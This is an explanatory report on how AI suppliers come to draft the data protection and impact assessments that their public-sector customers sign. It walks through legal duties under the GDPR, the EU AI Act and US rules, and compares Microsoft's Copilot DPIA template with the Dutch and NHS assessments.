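# When the AI supplier drafts the risk assessment its customer approves

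## What are these assessments, and how does the supplier come to write them?

Before an organisation starts using an AI system it has bought, it often has to write down what could go wrong and why it plans to go ahead. British councils, hospitals and doctors' surgeries do this routinely, and some governments elsewhere require something similar. The organisation that will use the system, the customer, signs the document, but quite often the company that makes or sells the system, the supplier, has written much of it.

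In the spring of 2025 the London Borough of Camden wanted to try Magic Notes, from a company named Beam, and Access NotesCentre, from the Access Group. Both tools record social workers' conversations with residents, transcribe them and draft a summary for the case file. The recordings would hold details of people's health, families and finances, so the council completed a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which its data protection officer approved on 15 May. Most of Camden Council's *Full Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025) reads as if council staff wrote it. But according to the passage on NotesCentre, Access will delete data at the end of the contract "in line with our Exit policy". The policy is Access's, so somebody seems to have pasted in the supplier's own text.

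A few pasted paragraphs are a mild case of supplier drafting. In its *Service Definition Document* (2025), which describes Magic Notes to public-sector buyers, Beam promises that DPIAs "are co-created and signed off" while a new customer is being set up. A supplier can go further and email the council a completed DPIA that it only has to sign. A prefilled assessment is a form that reaches the customer with some or all of the answers already filled in.

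### Three kinds of document

The DPIA is the most common of these assessments. European and UK data protection law requires one before an organisation uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. NHS England's *AI enabled ambient scribing products template DPIA* says this rule very probably covers AI scribes, medical tools similar to Magic Notes, because they process health data on a large scale using technology the public does not yet understand well. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI*, a guide for English councils, says the customer should describe how data move through the system and where AI is used, explain any margin of error, and estimate how many people the system affects and whether they would expect it. The customer then considers whether it needs the processing at all, or could achieve the same purpose with less.

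A table of risks comes next. For each risk, the assessor rates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, writes down a safeguard, and rates the risk again assuming the safeguard works. This second rating is called the residual risk. Camden council, for example, rated the intrusion of an AI tool into sensitive conversations as a high risk. It listed a security clearance, a privacy notice and the idea that people are growing used to AI tools as safeguards, then rated the residual risk as medium. The manager responsible for the data accepts or rejects the residual risk, and the data protection officer, who advises the organisation on data law, gives a view. The customer must consult the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, before it starts only if a residual risk is still high.

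An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is broader, covering what an automated system may do to people whether or not the harm comes from personal data. In Canada, it is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete. A senior official is responsible for the answers, and the score determines how many safeguards the system needs. No British law requires an AIA. The Local Government Association suggests that councils do one voluntarily and combine it with the DPIA and the assessment they make under equality law, but the result has no set consequences.

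An assurance case is an argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and ties each of those to evidence. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. For an AI scribe, the top claim might be that the tool is acceptably safe in a doctor's consultation. The smaller claims would be that serious errors are rare and that doctors catch the ones that occur, supported by test results and records of how doctors really use the tool. Unlike a questionnaire, which someone can fill in box by box without supporting any overall conclusion, an assurance case has to show how the evidence supports the top claim.

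Who approves an assurance case depends on the industry. In some industries, a regulator does. In the English health service, the customer also has a role, through a clinical safety process called DCB0160. Accurx, a large supplier of software to doctors' surgeries, tells its customers that this process is mandatory for any software "that can influence patient care". A clinician with safety training signs on the customer's behalf, and if the case is unconvincing, the product should stay switched off until something changes.

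### Who is who

Data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller is responsible for the DPIA. When a surgery uses a scribe, the surgery is normally the controller and the supplier is the processor. The EU's AI Act instead distinguishes the provider, which makes an AI system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses it professionally.

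A supplier is usually both provider and processor, but if it uses data for its own purposes, such as improving the product, it becomes a controller for that use. A DPIA that a customer takes from a supplier's website may therefore cover the supplier's use of the data and not the customer's. *Data Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), which Heidi Health, the maker of another scribe, wrote for the NHS, names Heidi as the controller, although the consultations it describes are between doctors and their patients.

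People who work on audits use a third set of terms. A first-party assessment is done by the supplier, a second-party assessment by the customer, and a third-party assessment by a body with no stake in the sale. The *GP DPO Advice Note Accurx Scribe AI* is a clear example of a second-party assessment. In it, a data protection officer acting for surgeries reviewed Accurx's security accreditations and a standard NHS questionnaire that the supplier had completed, and recorded no concerns about the answers. A prefilled DPIA is harder to classify, because the customer signs it as a second-party assessment but much of it is first-party work written by the supplier. A later reader who sees only the customer's name on the front has no easy way to know this.

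### How much the supplier writes

Some customers write their own assessments. Essex County Council told one of its committees that it had created a DPIA for Magic Notes. Even then, the council needs facts from the supplier, and the Local Government Association expects councils to reproduce technical information that suppliers give them.

In the lightest form of supplier drafting, the supplier provides only those facts. Rapid Health describes its *RH Data Processing Information Pack* (2025), for surgeries that use its triage software, as "not a DPIA but structured similarly". The similar structure lets a surgery copy the information into its own form. A comparable tool for American public bodies is the GovAI FactSheet, a standard disclosure that suppliers complete about their AI products. According to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), more than 300 public-sector organisations use it.

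The next kind of assessment is a template that the supplier has partly filled in. In its *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Template*, Accurx tells the surgery that it "as a Processor cannot complete it for you", then says in the next sentence that it has filled in the key parts. It leaves the surgery to choose a legal basis, count its patients, decide whom to consult, and say whether the tool achieves its purpose and whether something else would do as well. Accurx is right to leave these questions open. But it has also filled in the risk table, which lists seven risks, including an inaccurate transcript and a note saved to the wrong patient's record. Accurx has rated each risk before and after safeguards, put every residual risk at "Low", and entered "Yes" in every box under "Measure approved", but has left the signature lines blank.

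A completed form comes with even the signature filled in. Heidi's DPIA runs from the purpose of the product to nine rated risks, seven of them "Low" after safeguards and two "Medium", and Heidi's own data protection officer approved the measures in April 2024. A surgery can adopt such a document, adapt it or file it. Beam's "co-created" DPIAs fall somewhere between a template and a completed form, since Beam does not say who writes which part. *Procurement checklists for building equality and data protection into your AI commissioning* (2026), from LOTI, London's office for council technology, tells councils to begin the DPIA before inviting bids and revise it once the bids are in, and reminds staff that they may legitimately decide not to buy. An assessment started while the supplier is setting up a new customer comes after the decision whether to buy.

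A supplier can also bring in an outside expert to write the assessment. *Surgery Assist Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (Oskrochi, 2025) assesses a digital assistant that Hanley Health makes for surgeries. Oskrochi works for a separate firm, Curistica, and serves as data protection officer for the product. The document lists Oskrochi as both author and approver, and Hanley's managing director as reviewer. It covers only the usage data that Hanley collects for itself, so no surgery had to sign it. An outside expert's name on the cover can make an assessment look like a third party's when the expert is working on the supplier's behalf.

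In the last degree, the supplier's own AI tool generates the draft. Public examples are hard to find, but it would take little technical work. Beam already sells Magic Reports, which drafts statutory social-care reports from whatever files the user uploads, and a DPIA is less demanding than some of those reports. The product under assessment, or a closely related one, would then generate the first account of the product's risks.

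### Why customers accept the draft

Suppliers come to write these assessments mostly because they know things the customer does not. Camden's form lists six outside companies behind Magic Notes alone, for services including hosting, transcription, logins and customer support, and no social-work team could have worked that out by using the app. Suppliers also withhold some information deliberately. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses the term "intentional opacity" for details that companies conceal for commercial reasons. Councils openly ask suppliers for help. Gloucestershire County Council's notice to suppliers, *Data protection impact assessments*, warns them that the council may need their assistance because of their expertise in the product. The supplier's knowledge has limits too. Accurx's scribe runs on technology from another company, Tandem Health,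 so on some points Accurx is passing on what Tandem Health told it.

Buyers are also short of people who can assess AI. *Spending wisely* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024), which draws on interviews with 29 experts from 19 organisations about how English councils buy AI, found that buyers often rely on the industry's expertise and so cannot always make their own assessment of what a product will do to people. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari's *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes much the same problem in American states, where officials check price, qualifications and compliance with existing rules but typically lack the capacity to judge an algorithm's risks. Time is short as well. Camden planned to run Magic Notes for six weeks, and Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, an entry in the government's public register of algorithms,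 also records a pilot, followed by a twelve-month contract. LOTI reckons that some of the tasks on its checklists can take months, so a team with a six-week trial to run will welcome a draft from the supplier.

The third reason is that having the supplier write the assessment avoids duplicated work. Beam has worked with more than 100 local authorities. If each wrote its own description of the same servers and transcription model, they would all repeat the same work, and some would make mistakes. Public bodies see the benefit too. NHS North East London's *AI Scribes for Primary Care* offers surgeries an "overarching DPIA" for each of two scribes, which they can sign up to and adapt. But if the shared text understates a risk, every customer that adopts it understates that risk too.

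### The conflict of interest

This matters because the supplier has a financial stake in the outcome. Beam's *Order Form Magic Notes Subscription* (2025) records a one-year sale to North Northamptonshire Council for £48,000, payable in advance and non-refundable. If a supplier's draft leads a customer to say no, the supplier loses a sale of about that size and the renewals after it. It has much less to lose if the customer says yes and the product then makes mistakes. Beam does not warrant that use of Magic Notes will be error-free or that it will meet the council's requirements. These terms are ordinary for software, and they leave most of the risk of error with the customer and the people it serves.

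The people in social care records did not choose the AI transcription tool or draft or approve its risk assessment, and they may not be able to refuse its use. Camden expects to generally turn down objections to recording, because accepting one means doing without the tool. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a charity's summary of research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care and that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have appeared in official records. Parker's *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), written for the institute about the same research, which covered 17 authorities, warns of serious consequences where nobody reviews the output properly.

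The customer has reasons both to read the draft closely and to approve it. It is legally responsible and has to work with any faulty records, but it also wants to save the hours spent typing. The supplier that wrote the assessment gains from approval too, while much of the harm from a wrong approval falls on people who had no part in writing or approving it.

A supplier can tilt an assessment in its own favour without lying. A supplier with a hundred council customers would be foolish to misstate where its servers are, since one question would expose it. But honest people could disagree about whether a wrong transcript is a "remote" possibility or a likely one, or whether a message prompting a tired social worker to check the summary brings the risk down to "low", and the supplier has a reason to prefer one of the answers. It makes few of these judgements if it sends only a description of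 its data flows, but nearly all of them if it fills in the residual-risk column.

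## What does the law let a supplier write for its customer?

In Europe, the supplier may write nearly all of the risk assessment, including the residual-risk column. Data protection law makes the customer responsible for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) but does not require the customer's own staff to write it, and the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring customers to use what the supplier gives them. How much checking the customer's responsibility involves is less clear, and the most useful authority on that question is an English judgment about police cameras.

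### The customer's duty and the supplier's duty to help

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and the UK has its own, very similar version. Article 35 requires the controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The French regulator, CNIL, gives controllers the same instruction in *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)*. The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people whose data it will use.

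Article 28(3)(f) requires every contract between a controller and a processor to oblige the processor to help with the controller's DPIAs, as far as the nature of the work and the information the processor holds allow. A surgery can therefore insist on answers from the company behind its AI scribe. Article 28 neither requires the supplier to volunteer a finished draft nor forbids it.

The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of European data protection regulators, issued guidelines on DPIAs in 2017 (WP248 rev.01). They allow someone outside the organisation to carry out the DPIA, but the controller "remains ultimately accountable for that task". The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed those guidelines and later added, in its guidance on controllers and processors, that a processor can in practice carry out the assessment but the controller has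 to take the initiative. If a supplier sends a completed form unrequested while setting up the customer's account, the supplier has taken the initiative instead, although sending the form breaks no rule.

WP248 also covers manufacturers that assess their own products, using smart meters as an example. The manufacturer can write a DPIA for the meter, which can inform the DPIA of a utility company that installs it, but the utility must still assess its own specific use. The manufacturer knows how often the meter takes a reading and how it encrypts the data, but not whether the utility plans to study those readings for signs that a customer has moved out. Similarly, the maker of an AI scribe can explain where the audio goes, but does not know whether the doctors in a particular surgery have time to read the summaries.

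Several controllers can also share one DPIA if they use similar technology for the same purpose. The Working Party's example is a group of local authorities that each install similar CCTV. They may rely on a single reference assessment if they share or publish it, carry out its safeguards and justify having only one. NHS North East London's "overarching DPIA" for AI scribes seems to apply this idea. A supplier's prefilled form can save just as much typing, but the seller writes it, whereas the local authorities would be writing for themselves.

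The GDPR sets no minimum for how much of the thinking a controller must do itself, but it requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply. A manager who signs a form rating a risk as "low" and cannot explain the rating to the regulator would have trouble showing that the organisation had assessed anything. But this argument rests on a general principle, and a customer could reasonably complain that nobody has told it how much of the thinking it must do.

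### The Board's new template

A customer that wants to be open about its supplier's draft gets little help from the newest official form. The European Data Protection Board's *Template 2026 for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has one field for the team that conducted the assessment and one log of changes to the whole document. Neither shows who wrote a particular answer. In the accompanying *Template 2026 for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), the Board suggests that controllers can add a chart of who was responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Even if a council accurately listed its supplier in that chart, a reader would not know whether the supplier had drawn the data-flow diagram or decided that the residual risk was acceptable.

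The Board does separate the data protection officer's advice from the rest. That advice has its own box, and the controller must explain how it responded. A similar box for the supplier's text, or one more column in the risk table, would take very little work to add.

Other parts of the form would make it harder to sign a prefilled answer without thinking. The controller has to discuss whether each safeguard is appropriate and effective, and mark it as planned, partially implemented or implemented. According to the European Data Protection Board, a safeguard counts as implemented only if it is working in the live environment and there is evidence that it works as intended. A supplier that fills in the form before the customer switches the product on could not honestly mark a safeguard such as "staff check every summary" as implemented. The Board also describes the initial risk level as assigned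 by the controller, expects a responsible official such as a chief executive to approve the document, and lists "rejected" among the possible decisions.

The European Data Protection Board adopted the draft template for consultation on 10 March 2026. In *EDPB DPIA Template*, the Board invited comments until 9 June and promised to finalise the text afterwards. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Once it is final, national regulators will either adopt it as their only template or make their own forms compatible with it, so a field missing from it could be missing across Europe. The form is optional for now, as the Board explained in its announcement, *Enhancing compliance and consistency*. The law firm Matheson warned in *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* that a proposed change to EU law might make its use compulsory.

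### Relying on the supplier under the AI Act

The AI Act gives the supplier's text a formal role. Article 13 applies to high-risk systems, which include many that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits. The provider must supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and known limits, and how people should oversee it. The provider must also disclose known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26(9) requires deployers to use this information when they carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

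Article 13 of the AI Act improves on the GDPR in one respect, because it obliges the supplier to disclose its system's risks and limitations without being asked. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a supplier must help when the customer asks, so a customer that does not know what to ask may learn little. Suppliers may still not write these disclosures frankly, since they are also describing a product they want to sell.

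The provider also decides what the system is for. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends and sets out in its instructions, technical documents and even its sales materials (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A customer therefore starts its assessment from the supplier's description of how the product should be used. If its staff use the product differently, only the customer can notice.

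Article 27 requires a separate document, the fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty falls on public bodies, on private companies that provide public services, and on businesses that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, lists what the deployer must put in the assessment:

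- how it will use the system in its own processes
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking the provider's information into account
- how human oversight will work, according to the provider's instructions
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The most important rule for prefilled assessments is Article 27(2), which lets the deployer rely "in similar cases" on an earlier rights assessment or on an "existing" impact assessment by the provider. The Act does not define a similar case. On a generous reading, two councils that use the same benefits software are similar enough, and each may adopt the supplier's document. On a strict reading, their staff, claimants and complaints procedures must also be similar, which a supplier could hardly establish without examining each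 council.

The strict reading fits the rest of the article better. Most of the list concerns the deployer's own organisation and the people it serves, and the provider's knowledge is relevant mainly to the entries about harm and oversight. Recital 93 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* sets beside the provision, explains that deployers have a role because risks can come from how a system is used as well as from its design. If a deployer could satisfy Article 27 by filing the provider's document, it is hard to see what the article would add to the provider's own conformity assessment, the check that the product meets the Act's requirements. However, the article does contain the words "rely on", which a busy customer will probably quote.

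*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept this rule but changed how the rights assessment relates to the DPIA. In the original wording, the rights assessment had to "complement" the DPIA. Deployers may now refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them across, instead of writing the same description twice. A paragraph that a supplier wrote for a prefilled DPIA can therefore pass into the customer's DPIA, and then into a rights assessment that the customer sends to the authority supervising AI products, without any note of where it came from.

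The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announces a consultation that runs from 16 November 2026 to 15 January 2027. The Commission has asked deployers to try the draft on their own systems, and they will have to use the final version. A field for the source of each answer would be easy to add at this stage.

None of these duties applies yet. Articles 13, 26 and 27 take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding on benefits or sifting job applications. For AI in regulated products, Articles 13 and 26 take effect on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act does not bind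 a British council using AI in Britain.

### What South Wales Police took on trust

British public bodies do have to follow *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. The force began trialling live facial recognition in 2017. Its cameras scanned people in public places, and NeoFace Watch, software from the Japanese company NEC, compared their faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed the cameras had scanned him twice, in a shopping street and at a protest, and took the force to court.

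Bridges won on three of his five grounds, including that the force's DPIA was inadequate. The force had written it assuming that the scanning did not infringe the right to privacy. The judges disagreed, and so found that the DPIA had not properly assessed the risks or the measures needed to deal with them. So even a fully completed assessment can fail because its author began from the wrong premise.

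Another ground concerned the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires a public body to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination when it makes decisions. There was evidence that facial recognition software sometimes makes more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities. The force had never found out whether NeoFace Watch had this problem.

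The force relied on its supplier, NEC, instead. An NEC manager gave evidence that the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on faces from a wide range of ethnic groups. But NEC regarded the details as commercially confidential and would not release them, so nobody outside the company could test the claim. The judges thought NEC's position might be understandable, but the force could not discharge "its own, non-delegable, duty" by accepting an assurance it could not check. It should have tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software did not have an unacceptable bias.

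The force made two other arguments that could easily appear in an AI supplier's draft. The first was that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that this did not answer the question about equality, and that people also make mistakes when they identify faces. A DPIA that lists "a social worker will review each summary" as its answer to biased transcription has the same weakness. The force also relied on figures about the people the system had flagged. But the system deleted everyone else's images almost at once, so the force did not know the sex or ethnicity of the whole crowd and could not tell whether the software made more errors with some groups than with others.

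The court did not find that NeoFace Watch was biased, and it accepted that the equality duty requires only reasonable steps. The case concerned a new and intrusive police technology, so a council that buys transcription software for a small team could fairly argue that it needs to do less. The duty also does not bind ordinary private companies. Even so, no public body can safely stop inquiring because a supplier refuses to share evidence. Speech recognition has often made more mistakes with some accents than with others, and a council could test for that itself with a few dozen recordings.

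### The United States

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda instructing American federal agencies on AI. M-25-21 covers the use of AI and has its strictest rules for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and complete an impact assessment before using it. If the agency cannot see the code, model or data, it must find another way to test. It can question the system and observe the answers, or give the supplier test data and ask for the results. The second method is much weaker if nobody from the agency watches the test.

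The impact assessment must include the results of an independent review by someone within the agency who was not directly involved in developing the system. An official then has to accept the remaining risk. When the agency has bought the software, hardly anyone on its staff will have helped to develop it, so the reviewer could come from the office that chose the product and wants to start using it. The requirement keeps the supplier from reviewing its own work but does less to counter the customer's wish to approve the system. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive some of the requirements, with written reasons.

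M-25-22, which covers purchasing, tells agencies to write contracts that give them what they need to meet these requirements and to keep monitoring the system once it is in use. If an agency forgets to ask for test access before signing, the supplier may later charge for it or refuse to provide it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the federal government, has since written some of this into a standard contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government reserves the right to run automated tests on a supplier's language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend the model's use at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report a material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output less truthful. A DPIA or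 impact assessment describes the product as it was on a particular day, so a duty to report changes helps any customer that relies on the supplier's description. The right to test is of little use, though, to an agency with no staff to run the tests.

Outside government, Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 law on high-risk AI required businesses that use such systems to complete impact assessments, let them hire someone else to do it, and required developers to hand over the necessary documents. Some businesses with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped their own assessment if, among other conditions, they gave consumers the developer's instead.

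Colorado's legislature postponed that law and then rewrote it. According to Aona AI, a company that offers templates for AI impact assessments, the new version, SB 189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the compulsory assessments with transparency duties. Businesses in Colorado may still ask their suppliers for an assessment.

### Who is liable when the supplier's text proves wrong

If a regulator finds a DPIA inadequate, it will normally pursue the customer. A breach of Article 35 can cost the customer, as controller, up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Rijo (2026) reports in *DPIA* that FC Barcelona was fined under that article even though it had rated 14 of 17 risks as low. The customer has this duty even if the supplier wrote the ratings. The supplier can be fined for breaking rules that apply directly to processors, such as the duty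 to keep data secure, but the GDPR has no specific penalty for a supplier that understates the risks in a customer's assessment.

A person who suffers harm can claim compensation from the supplier or its customer under Article 82, but the supplier, as a processor, is liable only if it broke a rule addressed to processors or went outside the customer's lawful instructions. Suppose a supplier promises encryption in its draft but never encrypts the recordings, and a thief publishes them. The supplier has broken its own security duty, and the victims can sue it. If the supplier instead rates the risk of inaccurate summaries as "low" in the draft, and a false warning of suicidal thoughts ends up in someone's care record, the claim will more naturally be against the council. Where both are responsible for the same harm, the victim can recover the full amount from either, and whichever pays can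 reclaim the other's share.

The customer may then try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract, or for misrepresentation. English law makes this easier when the supplier got a fact wrong, such as the location of its servers, than when it gave an opinion, such as a risk rating of "low". But the courts have long made an exception when the party giving the opinion knows much more than the other. In *Smith v Land and House Property Corporation* (1884), the seller of a hotel called its tenant "most desirable" although the tenant had been struggling to pay the rent. The Court of Appeal held that when a seller who is better informed than the buyer gives such an opinion, the seller implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion. A council could argue that a supplier's risk rating implies the same, particularly if the supplier had error rates it did not share.

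That argument would be expensive to pursue, and a contract term such as Beam's refusal to warrant error-free use may hinder it. A customer would do better to have the supplier promise, before the customer signs, that the facts in its draft are accurate and that it will correct them when the product changes. Suppliers negotiate over these terms too. The GSA clause, as Will reported, caps a contractor's liability for the cost of removing its AI at 25% of the affected order when the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings.

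The AI Act will put more of the risk on suppliers. A provider whose instructions for use do not meet Article 13 will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and deployers will face the same maximum for breaches of Article 26. The Act's list of fines leaves out Article 27, so penalties for a poor rights assessment will depend on national law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets injured people claim against the maker of defective software without proving carelessness. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A family that loses its home care because of a mistake in an AI summary may not have suffered any of these harms.

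## How do a supplier's and a customer's assessments of the same product differ?

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a good test case because Microsoft has drafted a DPIA for its customers and several of them have written their own. Copilot is an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It can search the emails, files, chats and meeting transcripts that an employee has permission to open, and use them to draft a letter or summarise a meeting. In a public body, those files may include benefit claims, sickness records and complaints.

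In June 2025, Microsoft, the supplier, published *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment*, a template of about 50 pages for public-sector customers. Two Dutch bodies made their own assessments. SLM Rijk, part of the justice ministry, deals with software companies for central government, and SURF, an IT cooperative, does so for universities and research institutes. They published their findings in December 2024 and have since revised them. *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (Davenport, July 2025) assesses Copilot for NHS England, which runs a shared email and office system called NHS.net Connect.

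### What Microsoft fills in and what it leaves blank

Microsoft adapted its template from a sample form by the Irish data protection regulator. Under most questions, it gives the customer instructions and then an "illustrative example" of an answer, written in the customer's voice. In the example on data breaches, "we" have considered the matter and "are confident" that Microsoft 365 will let the customer meet its duties. Some version of "we are confident" appears 15 times, on subjects including data retention, transfers abroad and Microsoft's own compliance. A council that deleted the instructions and kept the examples would have vouched for Microsoft on all of these subjects, perhaps without checking anything.

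Microsoft tells customers that they remain responsible for the assessment and must adapt the text to their own use of Copilot. It leaves every risk rating blank, as well as the columns for residual risk and approval. Accurx filled in the ratings but left the surgery to set out the legal basis and search for alternatives, and Microsoft provides sample answers on both.

The sample answer on alternatives is that "there are no other less intrusive means to achieve the same outcomes". Microsoft's reasons are that Copilot works inside programs the staff already use, needs no second copy of the data and comes under the same security controls. Those are decent reasons to prefer Copilot to another company's assistant, but they do not help a council decide whether to keep AI away from its child protection files, or whether 50 licences would do instead of 5,000. The instructions above the example tell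 the customer to consider less intrusive methods, so a careful customer would notice that the sample answer leaves out such options.

The example on consultation is weaker still. Microsoft reminds the customer in its instructions to explain how it will seek the views of the people affected. But in the sample answer, the customer reviews Microsoft's online Trust Center and data protection terms, then carries out a risk assessment with no outside views except Microsoft's.

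Microsoft also suggests that a customer whose completed form shows a high residual risk contact its Microsoft representative before consulting the regulator. This may be innocent, since the regulator is likely to ask technical questions that only Microsoft can answer. But it also gives Microsoft a chance to persuade the customer to lower the rating before the regulator hears about it.

The other piece of advice is to consider safeguards only for risks that the customer rates as medium or high. But the risk table comes after more than 36 pages about Microsoft's existing protections. A customer could easily rate the danger of a stolen password as low because it has just read about two-step login, and then skip the safeguards column. It would never record that the low rating depends on two-step login, and nobody would be responsible for checking that staff had switched it on.

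### Whose behaviour counts as a risk

Microsoft's risk table has seven rows:

- data breach notification
- outsiders gaining access
- staff seeing data they should not see
- business continuity
- audit and monitoring
- enforcement of cloud policies
- data governance, which covers leaks and lost data

The examples in the table are realistic, such as a former civil servant whose login still works or a badly configured database that exposes citizens' records. The threats come mainly from hackers, careless staff and wrong settings. The safeguards are often Microsoft products, and the customer may have to buy at least one of them, Customer Lockbox, which controls access by Microsoft's engineers. None of the rows is about Microsoft itself collecting too much personal data, keeping it too long or failing to explain what it does with it.

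SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to Dutch government departments, reported four high risks and traced them mainly to Microsoft's lack of transparency. People could not properly exercise their right to see the data held about them. Organisations could not make sure that Copilot handled personal data accurately, and they had too little view of, or control over, the data that Microsoft said it needed to run the service. A department could not fix these problems by training its staff. SLM Rijk concluded that government bodies could not yet use Copilot lawfully, although small, properly supervised pilots could continue. Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) reported that SURF advised universities not to let staff and students use the tool.

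A supplier's draft can be accurate and still leave out the point in dispute, as Microsoft's template does on data retention. Microsoft begins the retention section by explaining that customers control retention. The sample answer covers chats, prompts and documents, and gives the periods after which Microsoft deletes a former customer's data. It gives no period for Copilot's diagnostic data, which record how the software performs and how people use it, although an earlier section describes these data at length.

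Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) gives the missing number: Microsoft kept such records for 18 months, with codes in place of names. Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out the update for SURF, judged this excessive. Kimmijser (2026) defended the period on Microsoft's behalf in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, writing that 18 months is a general maximum for its office products, that the data help keep the services secure and working, and that the policy complies with the law. Microsoft may be right about the law, which sets no number of months, but a customer that relied on the sample answer would not know that the retention period was disputed.

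If the difference were simply that suppliers overlook their own conduct and customers notice it, the NHS assessment should resemble the Dutch ones. In fact it is closer to Microsoft's. Davenport lists five risks:

- staff seeing information they should not see
- data breaches that result from such access
- misuse of the data after a breach
- staff who keep old permissions when they change jobs
- web searches that send data outside the UK and EU

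The list does not include diagnostic data or Microsoft's transparency. Much of the description of Copilot's protections comes from Microsoft, including three long paragraphs about the company's principles, which Davenport properly puts in quotation marks.

Davenport knew things about the NHS that Microsoft could not have put in a general template. Many health organisations share NHS.net Connect, so if a hospital employee marks a file as "public", every user of the system can open it, and Copilot may include it in an answer to someone at another organisation. Staff also move between NHS employers, and the assessment describes a new procedure that gives them a fresh account when they move, so they do not keep their old permissions. It also describes a setting that stops Copilot from reading files labelled as sensitive.

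Dutch municipalities have a similar problem. Their information security service, IBD (2025), warned them that Copilot can reach documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, wherever an organisation has not restricted access properly. Microsoft stresses that Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to see. Both can be true, because many organisations have accidentally given staff access to files that, before Copilot, they would have found only by chance.

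### What happens to false statements about people

Section 4.3 of Microsoft's template does cover accuracy in some detail. In the sample answer, the customer accepts responsibility for what its staff produce with Copilot, recognises that they may rely on it too much, and promises training and rules. Staff must always check for errors and must have "the time and expertise" to find them. Where the output could have legal or similarly serious consequences for someone, a qualified person should review the decision.

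Most of this is sensible, but the reasons for confidence that follow are weaker. One is that Microsoft chose the name "Copilot" to show that the product assists people and does not replace their judgement. According to the sample answer, this helps users form the right expectations. The template gives no figures for how often Copilot makes a false statement about a person or how often users catch one.

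Accuracy has no row in the risk table, so the table doesn't prompt the customer to estimate how likely a false statement is, how much harm it could do, or how much risk would remain after training. No manager has to accept that remaining risk, and a danger nobody has rated will never lead to a consultation with the regulator. A customer can add a row, and Microsoft presents its seven rows as areas to consider, not as a complete list. But a customer in a hurry is more likely to fill in the rows already there.

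Davenport handles accuracy similarly. The answer to the form's question about accurate data is mostly about staff correcting their own directory entries and emails. Elsewhere the assessment calls it "essential" for users to check Copilot's output, and the NHS's acceptable use policy requires this. Inaccurate output is not one of the five risks, so nobody has rated how well the checking is likely to work. An administrator who summarises 20 sets of meeting notes a day may not check the last few carefully.

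In the Dutch assessments, by contrast, inaccurate personal data was one of the original high risks, and Privacy Company still rated it medium in September 2025. Microsoft says the responsibility is shared. Writing for the company in *Microsoft Update*, de Ranitz argued that organisations must teach their users that Copilot predicts text and should not make decisions for them. SURF accepts part of this, since it wants institutions to monitor the quality of work that people produce with Copilot. But only Microsoft could provide some of what Privacy Company wanted, including changes to what users see on screen and more information about Copilot's filters.

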